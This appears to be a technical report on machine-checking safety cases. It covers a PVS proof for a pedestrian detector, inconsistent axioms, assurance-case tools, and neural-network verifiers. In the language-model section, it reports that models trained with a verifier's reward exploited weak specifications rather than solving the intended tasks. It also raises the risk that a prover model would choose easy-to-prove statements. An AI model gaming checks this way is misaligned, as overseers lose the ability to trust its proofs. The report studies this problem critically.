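Proving G1 then takes three more commands: `lemma E1`, `lemma E5` and `grind`. E1 holds for every Behavior, F₁ and F₂, and `grind` finds the values this proof needs, so the user does not have to type them in. The values are Cover for Behavior, Enlarge for F₁ and ground_truth for F₂, which turn E1 into "if E5, then G1".

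None of the eleven commands depends on neural networks. The proof would be equally valid if a person drew the boxes by hand, or if the post-processor shrank them. Only the premises are specific to this detector, so a team can retrain it and keep the proof, provided that the team establishes the premises again.

### What could establish each premise

Proving E4 takes only a definition and some mathematics. Schuster and colleagues describe a box by its centre, half-width and half-height. In those terms, A covers B if, both horizontally and vertically, the distance between their centres is at most A's half-size minus B's. If A covers B and B covers C, adding the two inequalities shows that A covers C. With this definition in the PVS file, E4 would be a theorem rather than an assumption.

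The definition of Cover has to be exact, though. Suppose a developer accepts covering 95 per cent of a box's area. If a label has twenty times the pedestrian's area, the pedestrian takes up 5 per cent of it, so a predicted box can cover the other 95 per cent and miss the pedestrian completely. E4 is false for this looser definition, so the proof no longer applies.

E2 holds by construction for every training pedestrian the detector finds, because the post-processor uses the largest factors that any training image needed. A single overlooked pedestrian in the training images makes E2 false, because there is no box to enlarge. The way developers measure the factors can hide such cases. Schuster and colleagues, for example, set a confidence threshold of 0.5 for predictions and measured only boxes whose IoU with the label reached a chosen minimum, so their factors support E2 only for the pedestrians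 who passed both filters. A program can check E2 by running the detector on every training image, but the team has to repeat the check whenever the network changes, even if the training images stay the same.

E3 calls for an audit of the labels, even when they come from a simulator. Schuster and colleagues used a CARLA dataset whose labels came from the simulator's own segmentation of each image, and these still needed manual adjustment and correction. Real photographs are harder to audit because the auditor has only the image to go by. Auditors will also usually check only a sample. If they check 1,000 labels at random out of 100,000 and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 300 are wrong, but E3 requires that none are. Adding a small margin to every label before measuring the factors would make E3 easier to defend, but it would also make the boxes larger.

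E1, as a generalisation premise, needs evidence from the operational domain itself.

### What E1 implies

Cheng and colleagues do not work out the consequences of E1. The following derivation starts from their formula but is original to this report.

Suppose that all the training images show daytime scenes. E1 allows F₂ to be any function from images to boxes, even one unrelated to pedestrians. Let F₂ return a box b0 for daytime images and a different box b1 for night images, and let Behavior mean "the second box is b0". Behavior then holds for every training image, so by E1 it holds for every image in the operational domain, which implies that the car will never drive at night. In the same way, E1 implies that any property shared by all the training images also belongs to every image in the operational domain.

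One property that all training images share is that they are training images. This gives the general result:

1. Let F₂ return b0 on training images and b1 on all others.
2. Let Behavior mean "the second box is b0". The choice of F₁ makes no difference.
3. F₂ returns b0 on every training image, so the first half of E1 is true.
4. By E1, F₂ returns b0 on every image in the operational domain.
5. F₂ returns b0 only on training images, so every image in the operational domain is a training image.

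Conversely, if every image in the operational domain is a training image, then whatever is true of all training images is true of all operational ones, so E1 holds. As long as there are at least two different boxes, E1 is therefore equivalent to the claim that the car will never encounter an image from outside its training set. If E1 holds, G1 covers only images on which the developer has already measured the boxes.

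Every real camera produces new images. Written as a premise, this is

N: ∃d: ODD(d) ∧ ¬Training(d)

which means that at least one image in the operational domain is not a training image. N contradicts E1, and from the two together anyone can prove anything. Call the new image d\*. By E1, d\* is a training image, so the statement "d\* is a training image, or no box ever covers a pedestrian" is true, because its first half is. By N, d\* is not a training image, so the second half must be the true one. Any other sentence could take its place. PVS would accept a proof of G1 from these premises, and also a proof that G1 is false.

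The published theory doesn't include N, so it does not contradict itself. In the terms used earlier, the argument is valid but, despite the paper's title, not sound for any real car. This matters little for the paper's purpose, which is to demonstrate the translation and the proof, but it would matter a great deal to a team that copied E1 into an actual safety case. Cheng and colleagues list a weaker, measurable version of E1 as future work.

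### Weaker versions of E1

The proof of G1 uses only one choice of F₁ and one of F₂, so an obvious repair is to fix F₁ as the enlargement and F₂ as the pedestrian's real position. Behavior can still be any relation, including "some training image had this enlarged box together with this real position". Every training image satisfies this relation by definition, so E1 implies that every pair of boxes that occurs in operation has already occurred in training.

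That is still far too strong. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about a trillion different boxes with whole-pixel corners, and a million training images with one pedestrian each can contain at most about one in a million of them. The premise becomes false as soon as a pedestrian appears in a box that differs by even one pixel from every box in the training set. Both counterexamples work because the property refers to the training set. Statistical replacements for E1 avoid this by limiting in advance which properties may carry over.

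The remaining step is to fix Behavior as well, which gives

E1′: (∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d))) → (∀d: ODD(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d)))

E1′ is compatible with N because all the premises are true in the following example. There are two images, both in the operational domain but only one in the training set. Each shows a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, with a label of 64 by 184 around the same centre, and the detector predicts the label exactly. In both images, the enlarged box covers the label and the label covers the pedestrian. No contradiction can therefore follow from the premises.

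But the first half of E1′ is E5 and the second half is G1. Since E5 is proved from E2, E3 and E4, E1′ is true exactly when G1 is true. To support E1′, a developer has to show that enlarged boxes cover pedestrians on images outside the training set, which is what the argument was meant to establish. The proof therefore doesn't reduce the empirical evidence the developer needs.

The formal work is still useful for planning the tests. Testers can run the detector on fresh images and check whether the enlarged boxes cover the labels. To conclude anything about pedestrians, they also need E4 to hold and the labels of the *test* images to cover the pedestrians. The original E3 mentions only the training set, so a team that follows it exactly could audit 100,000 training labels without checking the test labels, on which its test results depend.

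The IoU theorem that Schuster and colleagues proved gives a different set of premises. Nobody labels images in operation, so the premise has to compare the predicted box with the pedestrian's real box:

∀d: ODD(d) → IoU(DNN(d), ground_truth(d)) ≥ α

With the enlargement factor (2 − α)/α, G1 then follows directly, without E1, E2 or E3. But supporting the new premise with data requires labels again, because IoU can only be measured against a label. In the head-and-torso example, the measured IoU is 1, so no enlargement seems necessary. But the IoU with the real pedestrian is only 0.5, and the box has to triple in height to reach the feet.

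Each of these premises is a claim about every case, so a single counterexample makes it false. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, keep the form of a deduction from assumptions to guarantees but attach a degree of belief to each part. In their traffic-sign example, one claim is that the function classifies each image of a construction sign correctly, and the evidence is a recall of 0.98, meaning that the network found 98 per cent of the signs. The signs it missed make the claim false as a statement of logic, so the claim makes sense only as a matter of degree, which is how their calculation treats it.

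Herd and colleagues also require a separate claim about what happens when the assumptions fail. In their example, monitoring detects the failure and switches the function off. The pedestrian argument has no such claim, and the proof of G1 does not apply when E1 is false.

### Contradictory premises in practice

Experts can miss a contradiction among premises for years. *Systematic Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Time-Triggered Algorithms* (Rushby, 1999) used PVS to verify a general method for building time-triggered systems, in which several computers act on a shared schedule and each keeps its own clock. *A Note on Inconsistent Axioms in Rushby's Systematic Formal Verification* (Pike, 2005) showed that three of the theory's four main assumptions about clocks and messages lead to contradictions, two on their own and one when combined with minor axioms.

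One of the four is that a working clock always moves forward, so if time t1 is earlier than t2, the clock's reading is lower at t1 than at t2. This is impossible because the theory treats time as continuous and readings as whole numbers. If the clock shows 5 at the start of a second and 8 at the end, only 6 and 7 lie between, but the second contains infinitely many moments, each of which needs its own reading. The fix is to require only that the reading never goes down.

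Another assumption limits how fast a clock can drift. For any two times t1 and t2, the difference in readings has to lie between (1 − ρ)(t1 − t2) and (1 + ρ)(t1 − t2), where ρ is a small positive number. If ρ is 0.1 and t1 is ten units before t2, the difference has to be at least −9 and at most −11, which is impossible. Requiring t1 to be the later time removes this contradiction, but another remains because clock readings are whole numbers. Over half a unit of time, the reading has to advance by between 0.45 and 0.55, and no whole number lies in that range.

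Pike found the errors by accident. *Modeling Time-Triggered Protocols and Verifying Their Real-Time Schedules* (Pike, 2007) recounts that he had added his own axioms to Rushby's theory and feared he had introduced a contradiction. He tried to construct an example that satisfied all the axioms and could not find one. It took him "longer than I'd like to admit" to realise that the fault lay in the original. Referees had passed the axioms twice, and researchers who cited the work, including Pike, had also missed the errors. Rushby's own proofs did not use the contradictions, so his results still held. Someone who reused the theory less carefully could have proved a false result, and PVS would have accepted the proof.

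*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) points out that a malicious developer who finds such a flaw in a theory or tool could also exploit it to prove any property of any product and obtain a certificate for that product.

An example in which all the premises are true, like the world of two images above, rules out a contradiction. Logicians call such an example a *model*. *Theory Interpretations in PVS* (Owre, Shankar and Butler, 2001) describes a mechanism for exhibiting one. The user supplies a concrete meaning for each undefined term, and PVS turns every axiom into a statement to prove about those meanings. Muñoz's NASA lecture *Theory Interpretations* applies this to the corrected clock axiom by interpreting the clock as the function that rounds a time down to a whole number. PVS then requires a proof that a later time never rounds down to a lower number. The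 method can miss a contradiction, because PVS generates nothing to prove for an axiom that says 1 = 0, presumably since that axiom contains no undefined term to interpret.

A *model finder* searches for such an example automatically, usually among very small worlds. Alternatively, a prover can try to derive an obvious falsehood from the premises. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes a version of this for program verification, in which the tool adds the statement "assert false" to each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reached that statement, and the original proof was *vacuous*, or true only because its assumptions excluded every case. Automated search can also find contradictions that nobody suspected. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, by Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, reports that the prover Leo-II found the axioms in a manuscript by the logician Kurt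 Gödel inconsistent in 2013, though they had circulated since the early 1970s. The researchers then needed considerable time to understand the machine's refutation.

A routine consistency check would not have caught the problem with E1. E1 to E4 are consistent on their own, and a model finder could show this by returning a world with a single image that belongs to both the training set and the operational domain. The problem shows up only if someone notices that this example contains no new images, or adds N and the existence of two different boxes before the search. With these additions, no model of any size exists. A failed search does not rule out a larger model, but a prover can do so by deriving 1 = 0.

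The definition of the operational domain needs the same check. G1 applies only to images that satisfy ODD. If one engineer restricts the domain to daylight and another restricts it to darkness with the headlights on, no image satisfies both conditions, and G1 is true of every detector, including one that never draws a box. Requiring in the theory that at least one image satisfies ODD would expose the mistake. Requiring that a few specific images satisfy it, such as a wet road or a child beside a parked van, would also catch definitions that are too narrow.

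For the same reason, a reviewer should read the assumptions of a finished proof before its conclusion. A reviewer who first reads in G1 that the boxes cover the pedestrians, and learns that PVS has checked the proof, may see little reason to read further. Starting with E1 lets the reviewer test that assumption on a case with a known answer, such as yesterday's test drive. If every training image dates from before yesterday, E1 implies that the drive took place outside the operational domain.

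## Machine-checking a whole safety case: tools, costs and objections

The PVS proof covers one goal and four premises. A full safety case for a car with a pedestrian detector would also contain hazard logs, test reports, label audits and engineers' judgements, mostly written in English. A theorem prover cannot check an English sentence, so tools for whole safety cases check the formal parts and help people keep track of the rest.

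### Prose and theorems in one document

Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, extended the interactive prover Isabelle into an editor for safety cases. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is an industry standard that unifies GSN with similar notations. An Isabelle file can already hold ordinary text beside definitions and proofs. Isabelle/SACM adds commands for claims, evidence and the inferences that connect them. The same team, in *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (2020), gives a small example:

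- C1: The system is acceptably safe.
- C2: The design mitigates every identified hazard. The hazard log supplies the context.
- C3: The design mitigates hazard H1. The evidence is FV1, a theorem proved in Isabelle.
- C4: The design mitigates hazard H2. The author has marked this claim `needsSupport`.

An inference command records that C2 supports C1.

Isabelle checks every reference in the file. If the text cites FV1 as a theorem, Isabelle checks that FV1 exists, is a theorem and has a complete proof, and raises an error if not. It can also check whether every claim has support. When someone edits a definition, Isabelle rechecks whatever depends on it. If the pedestrian argument were in such a file and an engineer relaxed the definition of Cover to 95 per cent of a box's area, the proof that covering is transitive would fail, and Isabelle would flag the claims that cite it.

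The tool does not check that C2 implies C1. Both are English sentences, and Isabelle/SACM stores claims and inferences as parts of the document, outside the logic in which Isabelle proves theorems. It would therefore accept an irrelevant claim, such as that the vehicle is yellow, as support for C1. It also does not check that the English of C3 matches the content of FV1, which might concern a different hazard, so a reviewer has to read both. Foster and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that nobody can fully formalise a safety case because formal methods work on models, which people have to validate informally.

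### A secure door and an underwater robot

Their main test was Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area. A visitor presents a card with certificates for identity, clearance and fingerprint, and the system checks them before it unlocks the door. The original developers had specified Tokeneer formally, and it had passed an independent security assessment at level 5 of the Common Criteria, an international standard.

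Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables, 38 top-level operations and 30 invariants (conditions that must hold in every state). Proving that the operations preserve the invariants produced several hundred separate proof tasks. They then proved three security properties that the original developers could argue only semi-formally. They also found that the original specification lacked a few invariants that the proofs needed, much as the pedestrian argument was found to lack premise E3. Without these invariants, the written conditions were too weak to prove that the door would never open to the wrong person, though this need not mean that it ever did.

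The other system was the safety controller of an underwater robot, which slows the robot near obstacles and steers it away from collisions. Foster and colleagues gave every physical quantity a unit, so that Isabelle can reject a formula that compares a distance with a speed. They also had to choose one meaning of "velocity" for each formula, whereas an English reader can easily miss that the word's meaning changes between requirements. One requirement lets the robot enter its normal operating mode only if its velocity is below 0.1 metres per second, counting movement in all directions, including depth. Another triggers a cautious mode near an obstacle if the horizontal or the vertical velocity exceeds 0.1. A robot that moves forward at 0.08 and sinks at 0.08 has an overall speed of about 0.113, which is too fast to enter the normal mode, although neither of its separate speeds is high enough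 to trigger the cautious mode.

The tool's developers carried out these case studies, the second with an industrial partner. The studies show that the method can handle systems of this size, but not how many of the same gaps a careful reader would have found without Isabelle.

### Assurance 2.0: nowhere for a doubt to hide

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, focus on the steps between English claims, which Isabelle/SACM leaves to the reader. They ask authors to make these steps deductive where possible and to acknowledge the gap where not. The argument stays in English, and reviewers treat it as an approximation to a valid proof from plausible premises.

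Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a test process is sound. It rests on three subclaims: the test procedure is sound, the tested software is the software that will actually run, and the oracle, which judges whether each test outcome is correct, is sound. These subclaims don't imply the conclusion, because something else, such as a faulty test computer, could spoil the tests. They therefore add a *side claim* that there are no other threats to the tests. This makes the step deductive, but the side claim needs evidence of its own, much like a hazard analysis. For the early stages of a project, when nobody has that evidence, they suggest a placeholder side claim that reads "something missing here", which stays unsupported and so keeps the gap visible.

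A team might argue that the pedestrian detector works by day and by night. The side claim would be that every image in the operational domain shows day or night, which a reviewer could question by asking about dusk and tunnels.

The method also requires authors to search for defeaters and record them. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the team having validated its oracle on the previous version of the software. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Authors can look for both by writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. They must then show that each defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove it, or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case *indefeasible* when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. They also use probabilities to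 weigh evidence, mostly without assigning numbers.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and describe current records of doubts as ad hoc and inconsistent. They propose a standard form that records, among other things, who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerns, and what risk remains after the fix. They tried the form on two case studies and left user studies to later work.

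### Proving a type of step once

Many steps recur across safety cases, so it makes sense to prove them once and reuse the proofs. *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that converts informal claims into properties in the prover Lean, splits them into smaller ones and generates proofs that the split is correct. The paper demonstrates the tool on two safety cases from the literature.

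Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a simple example of such a template. The goal is that every x in a set S has some property P. The author supplies sets X₁, …, Xₙ, and the template creates one subgoal for each, that every x in Xᵢ has P. The argument is sound if

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

The proof is short, because any x in S belongs to at least one of the sets Xᵢ, and the subgoal for that set gives P(x). *PLACIDUS* (2024), an earlier project on the same idea, defines a template in Lean as a function from a claim to a list of smaller arguments. It notes that many templates are valid only under a condition like the one used here, that the sets Xᵢ together cover S. Such a condition plays the same role as a side claim in Assurance 2.0, but it is now a formula, and Lean will not certify the step without it.

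Whether the condition is easy to prove depends on how the author defines the sets. If X₁ contains the images taken with the sun above the horizon and X₂ all the others, completeness follows from the definitions. If X₁ contains images taken with the headlights off and X₂ those taken on low beam, completeness is false if any images are taken on full beam, because they belong to neither set.

Murphy and colleagues also deal with manufacturers that sell many variants of one product. A product with n optional features can have up to 2ⁿ variants, so 20 features allow more than a million, too many to write a safety case for each. Their "lifted" templates build one argument for the whole family. To be correct, a lifted template must give the same result for each variant as the ordinary template applied to that variant alone. The team proved this kind of correctness in Lean and built a case for a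 family of medical devices.

### Searching a case for conflicts

A case can contradict itself even if each step is well formed, for instance because different teams wrote its branches. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) translate an entire Assurance 2.0 case into a logic program made up of facts and if-then rules. They search it with a reasoner called s(CASP), which works backwards from a question to the facts that would answer it.

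The author first tags each statement with an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software of the open-source drone ArduCopter, and the property is "fit for purpose". A plug-in then turns evidence into facts, argument steps into rules, and defeaters into conditions that block those rules.

The paper's introductory example is a case meant to convince a father that Tim, a student, is a safe driver who can take his son to a football game. Part of it, much simplified, could look like this:

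```
safe_driver(tim)  if  licensed(tim), no_accidents(tim), no defeater stands
licensed(tim)
no_accidents(tim)
had_accident(tim)
conflict          if  no_accidents(X), had_accident(X)
```

The official driving record supplies `no_accidents(tim)`. The next line comes from a testimonial that praises Tim's driving but mentions a minor accident missing from the record. When the user searches for conflicts, s(CASP) substitutes `tim` for X and reports that the last rule applies. If the father also records the defeater that Tim's licence is from a different state, the query "Is Tim a safe driver?" fails. The negated query succeeds, and s(CASP) returns the unresolved defeater as the explanation.

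Other rules detect gaps. In the ArduCopter case, one rule required every assessment to be complete, and the search returned the security assessment as incomplete.

The reasoner works only with what people have put into the program. It detects the conflict about Tim because someone tagged the testimonial with "had an accident" and someone wrote a rule that this conflicts with "no accidents". If the tag had been "drives well", the reasoner would have missed the conflict, because the accident would have been mentioned only in the prose. "No defeater stands" means only that the program contains no unresolved defeater, so a team that never looked for doubts passes this check easily. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate avionics and nuclear safety cases, but give no figures for errors found or time saved.

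### Graydon's objection

Patrick Graydon had asked for such figures nine years earlier, in his 2015 paper *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution In Search of a Problem?* He searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety and security arguments, selected 72 papers by title and abstract, and kept twenty after reading the full texts. The proposals ranged from a stricter syntax for GSN diagrams to a translation of the argument into symbolic logic. Six of the twenty claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in a conclusion. None offered substantial evidence for this, or even for the existence of a problem that formalisation could solve. Only Rushby had openly called the benefit a hypothesis that needed testing.

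Graydon's argument depends on the difference between formal and informal fallacies. A *formal* fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form, and it remains visible when meaningless symbols replace all the names. An *informal* fallacy depends on meaning. He illustrates this with a short program in the logic language Prolog. Its premises are that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that if a kind of thing is next to rivers, each instance of it is next to a river. Prolog derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. The derivation is correct, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the side of a river in the second.

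If safety cases mostly contain informal fallacies, a prover will miss most of their errors. The best evidence Graydon could find was a 2006 review of three safety arguments by William Greenwell and others, which had found 45 fallacies:

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The premises are not appropriate to the claim. | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | A term or sentence is ambiguous. | 10 |
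| Omission of key evidence | The argument leaves out something it needs. | 5 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader. | 5 |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | What holds for some cases becomes a claim about all. | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The premises support something else. | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | What holds for each part becomes a claim about the whole. | 2 |

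Graydon judges that none of the seven kinds is strictly formal. A prover can stop an author from deriving the wrong conclusion from symbolic premises. But the author can still add a rule that code review and passed unit tests imply that the program meets its deadlines, and the prover will apply that rule.

Three arguments are a small sample, and the two reviewers each overlooked fallacies that the other had flagged. Graydon points out that nobody knew how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies, so the count cannot show that such errors are rare. In a later survey, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted defeaters from ten papers and their own work on drones into seven categories, only one of which is logical fallacies. Other categories concern the operating context, such as a pilot who miscalculates the flight time, or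 the evidence, such as a wind model trained without data on the air currents around tall buildings. The survey is consistent with the count, but it cannot show whether formal fallacies are rare either, because the categories do not indicate how often each kind of error occurs.

The second half of the objection concerns the people who read a safety case. Managers, operators, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all use it, often for as long as the system is in service, and many of them never studied symbolic logic. Graydon warns that formalisation could make the system less safe if these readers misread the case and cause more errors than the prover catches.

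He also doubts that people can leave the logic to the prover and review only the premises, as Rushby hoped. Engineers might measure how long a task takes, assuming nothing interrupts it, and then use that figure in the argument for a task that other tasks do interrupt. Only someone who follows the argument will notice. One answer is that the premise should state the condition, so that the proof fails if the argument omits it. But whoever writes the premise must already know that interruptions matter, and a reviewer who sees only the premise has little reason to think of them.

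Making a step deductive moves its uncertainty into a premise rather than removing it. If an argument assumes that hazard identification "was done adequately", its conclusion that the design handles all hazards is uncertain. Changing the premise to "the team has identified all hazards" makes the step deductive, but the new premise is just as uncertain. The same is true of the side claims in Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably reply that moving the doubt is useful because a reviewer can then find it and ask for evidence.

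Graydon proposed five experiments to settle the question. They would measure:

- how much time automatic checking saves reviewers, and how many formal fallacies they miss without it;
- how long it takes to translate an argument into logic;
- how fast and how well people from different professions read the formal version;
- how many mistakes people make when they fill in templates with and without tool support;
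- how long assessors need to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and how far they agree.

### How far later work answers him

The newer methods are easier to read because they leave most of the argument in English, but they also check less of it. In Isabelle/SACM, people still have to judge the inferences between claims, and s(CASP) works on the tags rather than the full sentences. The emphasis on defeaters better suits the errors in Greenwell's table, since people can record a doubt about meaning or relevance as easily as one about logic.

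Formalisation can also expose some informal fallacies, because the translator has to decide what each sentence means. This happened with "ground-truth label" in the pedestrian argument and "velocity" in the robot's requirements. Ambiguity accounts for ten of the 45 fallacies in the table, so this benefit could be substantial. But it comes from the translator, not the prover. If Cheng and colleagues had used one symbol for both the label and the pedestrian's real position, they would have repeated the Desert Bank mistake, and PVS would have accepted the proof without E3.

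The evidence for these methods consists of worked cases and users' reactions, rather than the controlled comparisons Graydon asked for. It reasonably supports the claim that formalisation finds real gaps in specifications. It is still uncertain whether formalisation finds enough gaps to justify the effort and the loss of some readers.

### What language models change

Language models could reduce the effort of formalisation. They can suggest doubts, translate prose into logic and write proofs, but the quality of the evidence varies widely across these three tasks.

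*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested whether language models can find defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case. In initial results on two systems, the models found defeaters that analysts already knew and some plausible new ones. *SmartGSN* (2024) lists two further projects of this kind and one that used GPT-4 to write safety cases. Such suggestions can help a team that has run out of ideas, but someone still has to decide which doubts matter and answer them.

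Help with translation has been more modest. Murugesan and colleagues added language models to their editor to extract the object, property and environment from each sentence, because entering them by hand is tedious. In 2024 they called this support limited, and it covers only these three tags, which are far simpler than a formula such as E1.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, provides recent measurements for writing proofs. Tan trained open-source models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using the verifier's result as the reward. Tan also built a search procedure for Lean that splits a hard proof into smaller goals, tries them separately and uses Lean's error messages to repair failed attempts.

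| Experiment | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, first set of tasks | 2.2% | 58.1% |
| Dafny, after removing weak tasks, with several attempts per task | 9.7% | 31.1% |
| Lean, pilot set | 46.2% with simple repair | 69.2% with the full search |
| Lean, tasks unsolved before | 0 of 42 | 7 of 42 |

Results remained weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, which require work across a whole code repository. Stronger models may well do better. In mathematics, according to Tan, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88 per cent of a benchmark of competition and graduate-level problems, with Lean checking the proofs.

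None of these tasks was a safety argument, and the time saved by automation would vary widely between cases. Cheng and colleagues needed only eleven commands for the pedestrian proof, so automating them would have saved little time. Their difficulty was finding the right premises. Automation could save a team a lot of time on Tokeneer, which has several hundred proof tasks.

### Whether the formula means what the engineer meant

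The result in the first row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because Tan found that many of the successful programs exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the verifier correctly accepts the proof. Tan therefore removed weak and underspecified tasks before the second experiment. The containment claim for the pedestrian detector has a similar weakness, since a box around the entire image always covers the pedestrian.

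A specification can also look right and still permit something dangerous. Murphy and colleagues give the example of a device that must reach a safe state after an alarm. Their formula is

G(Alarm ⇒ F(Safe))

where G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or some later one". A model checker, which explores the possible behaviours of a system model, can confirm that the model satisfies this formula. But the formula sets no deadline. A device that sounds an alarm today and reaches a safe state next week satisfies it. So does a device with a broken sensor that never raises an alarm. Murphy and colleagues therefore make "the specification correctly formalises the property" a separate goal in the safety case, and the evidence for that goal is expert opinion.

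Making proofs easier to produce does not strengthen this evidence. It may even add to the experts' work, because they have to read every formula, and a team might now prove hundreds in an afternoon. The risk grows if a language model writes the formulas as well as the proofs. Tan's models could exploit only the weaknesses already in the tasks, but a model that is trained to produce finished proofs and can also choose what to prove could end up choosing statements that are easy to prove.

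Proofs that take little effort can still help people examine a formula. An engineer can describe a concrete behaviour, such as an alarm at noon and a safe state at noon the next day, and use the prover to check whether the formula allows it. If it does, the formula is clearly missing a deadline. However, someone has to think of the behaviour first. Another check is to run the specification against working software. According to Tan, Amazon tested a Lean specification for Cedar, a language for access rules, against the production code. Such tests reveal differences between the specification and the code, but not a mistake that is in both.

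Writing the formal statement can be slow even for experts with an exact source. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a result by Peter Scholze in Lean, a team of mathematicians took a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem, even though every term in it already had a mathematical definition. An engineer who wants to translate "the box covers the pedestrian" has no exact pixel-level definition of a pedestrian, so a proof about the network has to start from a property defined in terms of pixels.

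## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A network verifier takes a trained network, a formula for a set of inputs, and a formula for the acceptable outputs. It tries to prove the property that every input in the set gives an acceptable output. For the pedestrian detector, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are box coordinates and confidence scores. If the property is false, the verifier may find an input that violates it. If the problem is too hard, the verifier runs out of time.

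### How a verifier works

The following network has one input, two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h1 − h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. A neuron is *active* when the number in its brackets is positive. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method is to calculate a range for each value. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does h1. The number x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.5. Therefore y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it combines h1 = 1, which requires x = 1, with h2 = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

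A verifier can do better by splitting the problem on whether h2 is active:

- If x ≤ 0.5, then h2 = 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, then h2 = x − 0.5 and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

So y never exceeds 0.5, and the claim is true. The neuron h1 needs no split because x is never negative.

The split works because the network is linear in each case, which lets the two x terms cancel. With ranges alone, the second case would again give h1 ≤ 1, h2 ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1. Ranges can still prove the property if the verifier cuts the input's range into small pieces. On a piece from a to b above 0.5, they give y ≤ b − (a − 0.5), which is 0.5 plus the width of the piece. Five pieces of width 0.1 are therefore enough for the upper half, and one piece is enough for the lower half. This is practical for one input but not for an image, because cutting the range of each of 1,000 pixel values in two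 gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

Modern verifiers mostly use straight lines as bounds. For any slope λ between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least λz. This gives h2 ≥ λ(x − 0.5) and therefore

y ≤ x − λ(x − 0.5) ≤ 1 − λ/2

With λ = 0 the bound is 1, and with λ = 0.5 it is 0.75. Any λ of at least 0.8 proves the claim without a split. In a large network, the verifier searches for good slopes for all neurons at once, usually on a graphics processor (GPU), and splits neurons into cases only where the bounds are still too weak.

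No method could have proved the claim y ≤ 0.4, because x = 0.5 is a counterexample. Many tools first run a quick search for a counterexample, since finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary.

### Why the cases multiply

Every neuron that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. With 20 neurons that is about a million, and with 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice a verifier skips most of these cases, because many neurons stay active, or stay inactive, for the whole input set, and a single bound often proves the property for many cases at once.

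No known method avoids the growth for every network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron per clause and use further neurons to exclude values between 0 and 1. The total can then be 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving that the total is never 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody has found a fast method for all 3-SAT puzzles, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

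*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all 100. Some problems with a hundred variables are therefore tractable, but the exponential worst case means that nobody can promise in advance how long a proof will take.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

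Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others published in 2017, drew wide attention to network verification. It extended a standard procedure for linear inequalities to networks with ReLU neurons, and considered a neuron's two linear cases separately only when it had to. It was tested on 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and returns a score for each of five turn advisories. One of the ten properties tested is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, a situation that can be described by a range for each of the five inputs.

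The original verification took between seconds and days per problem, and some runs never finished, according to Ladner and colleagues. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving 139 and refuting 47. For each refutation, the verifier gives a specific encounter between two aircraft, which engineers can replay to judge whether the advisory is dangerous.

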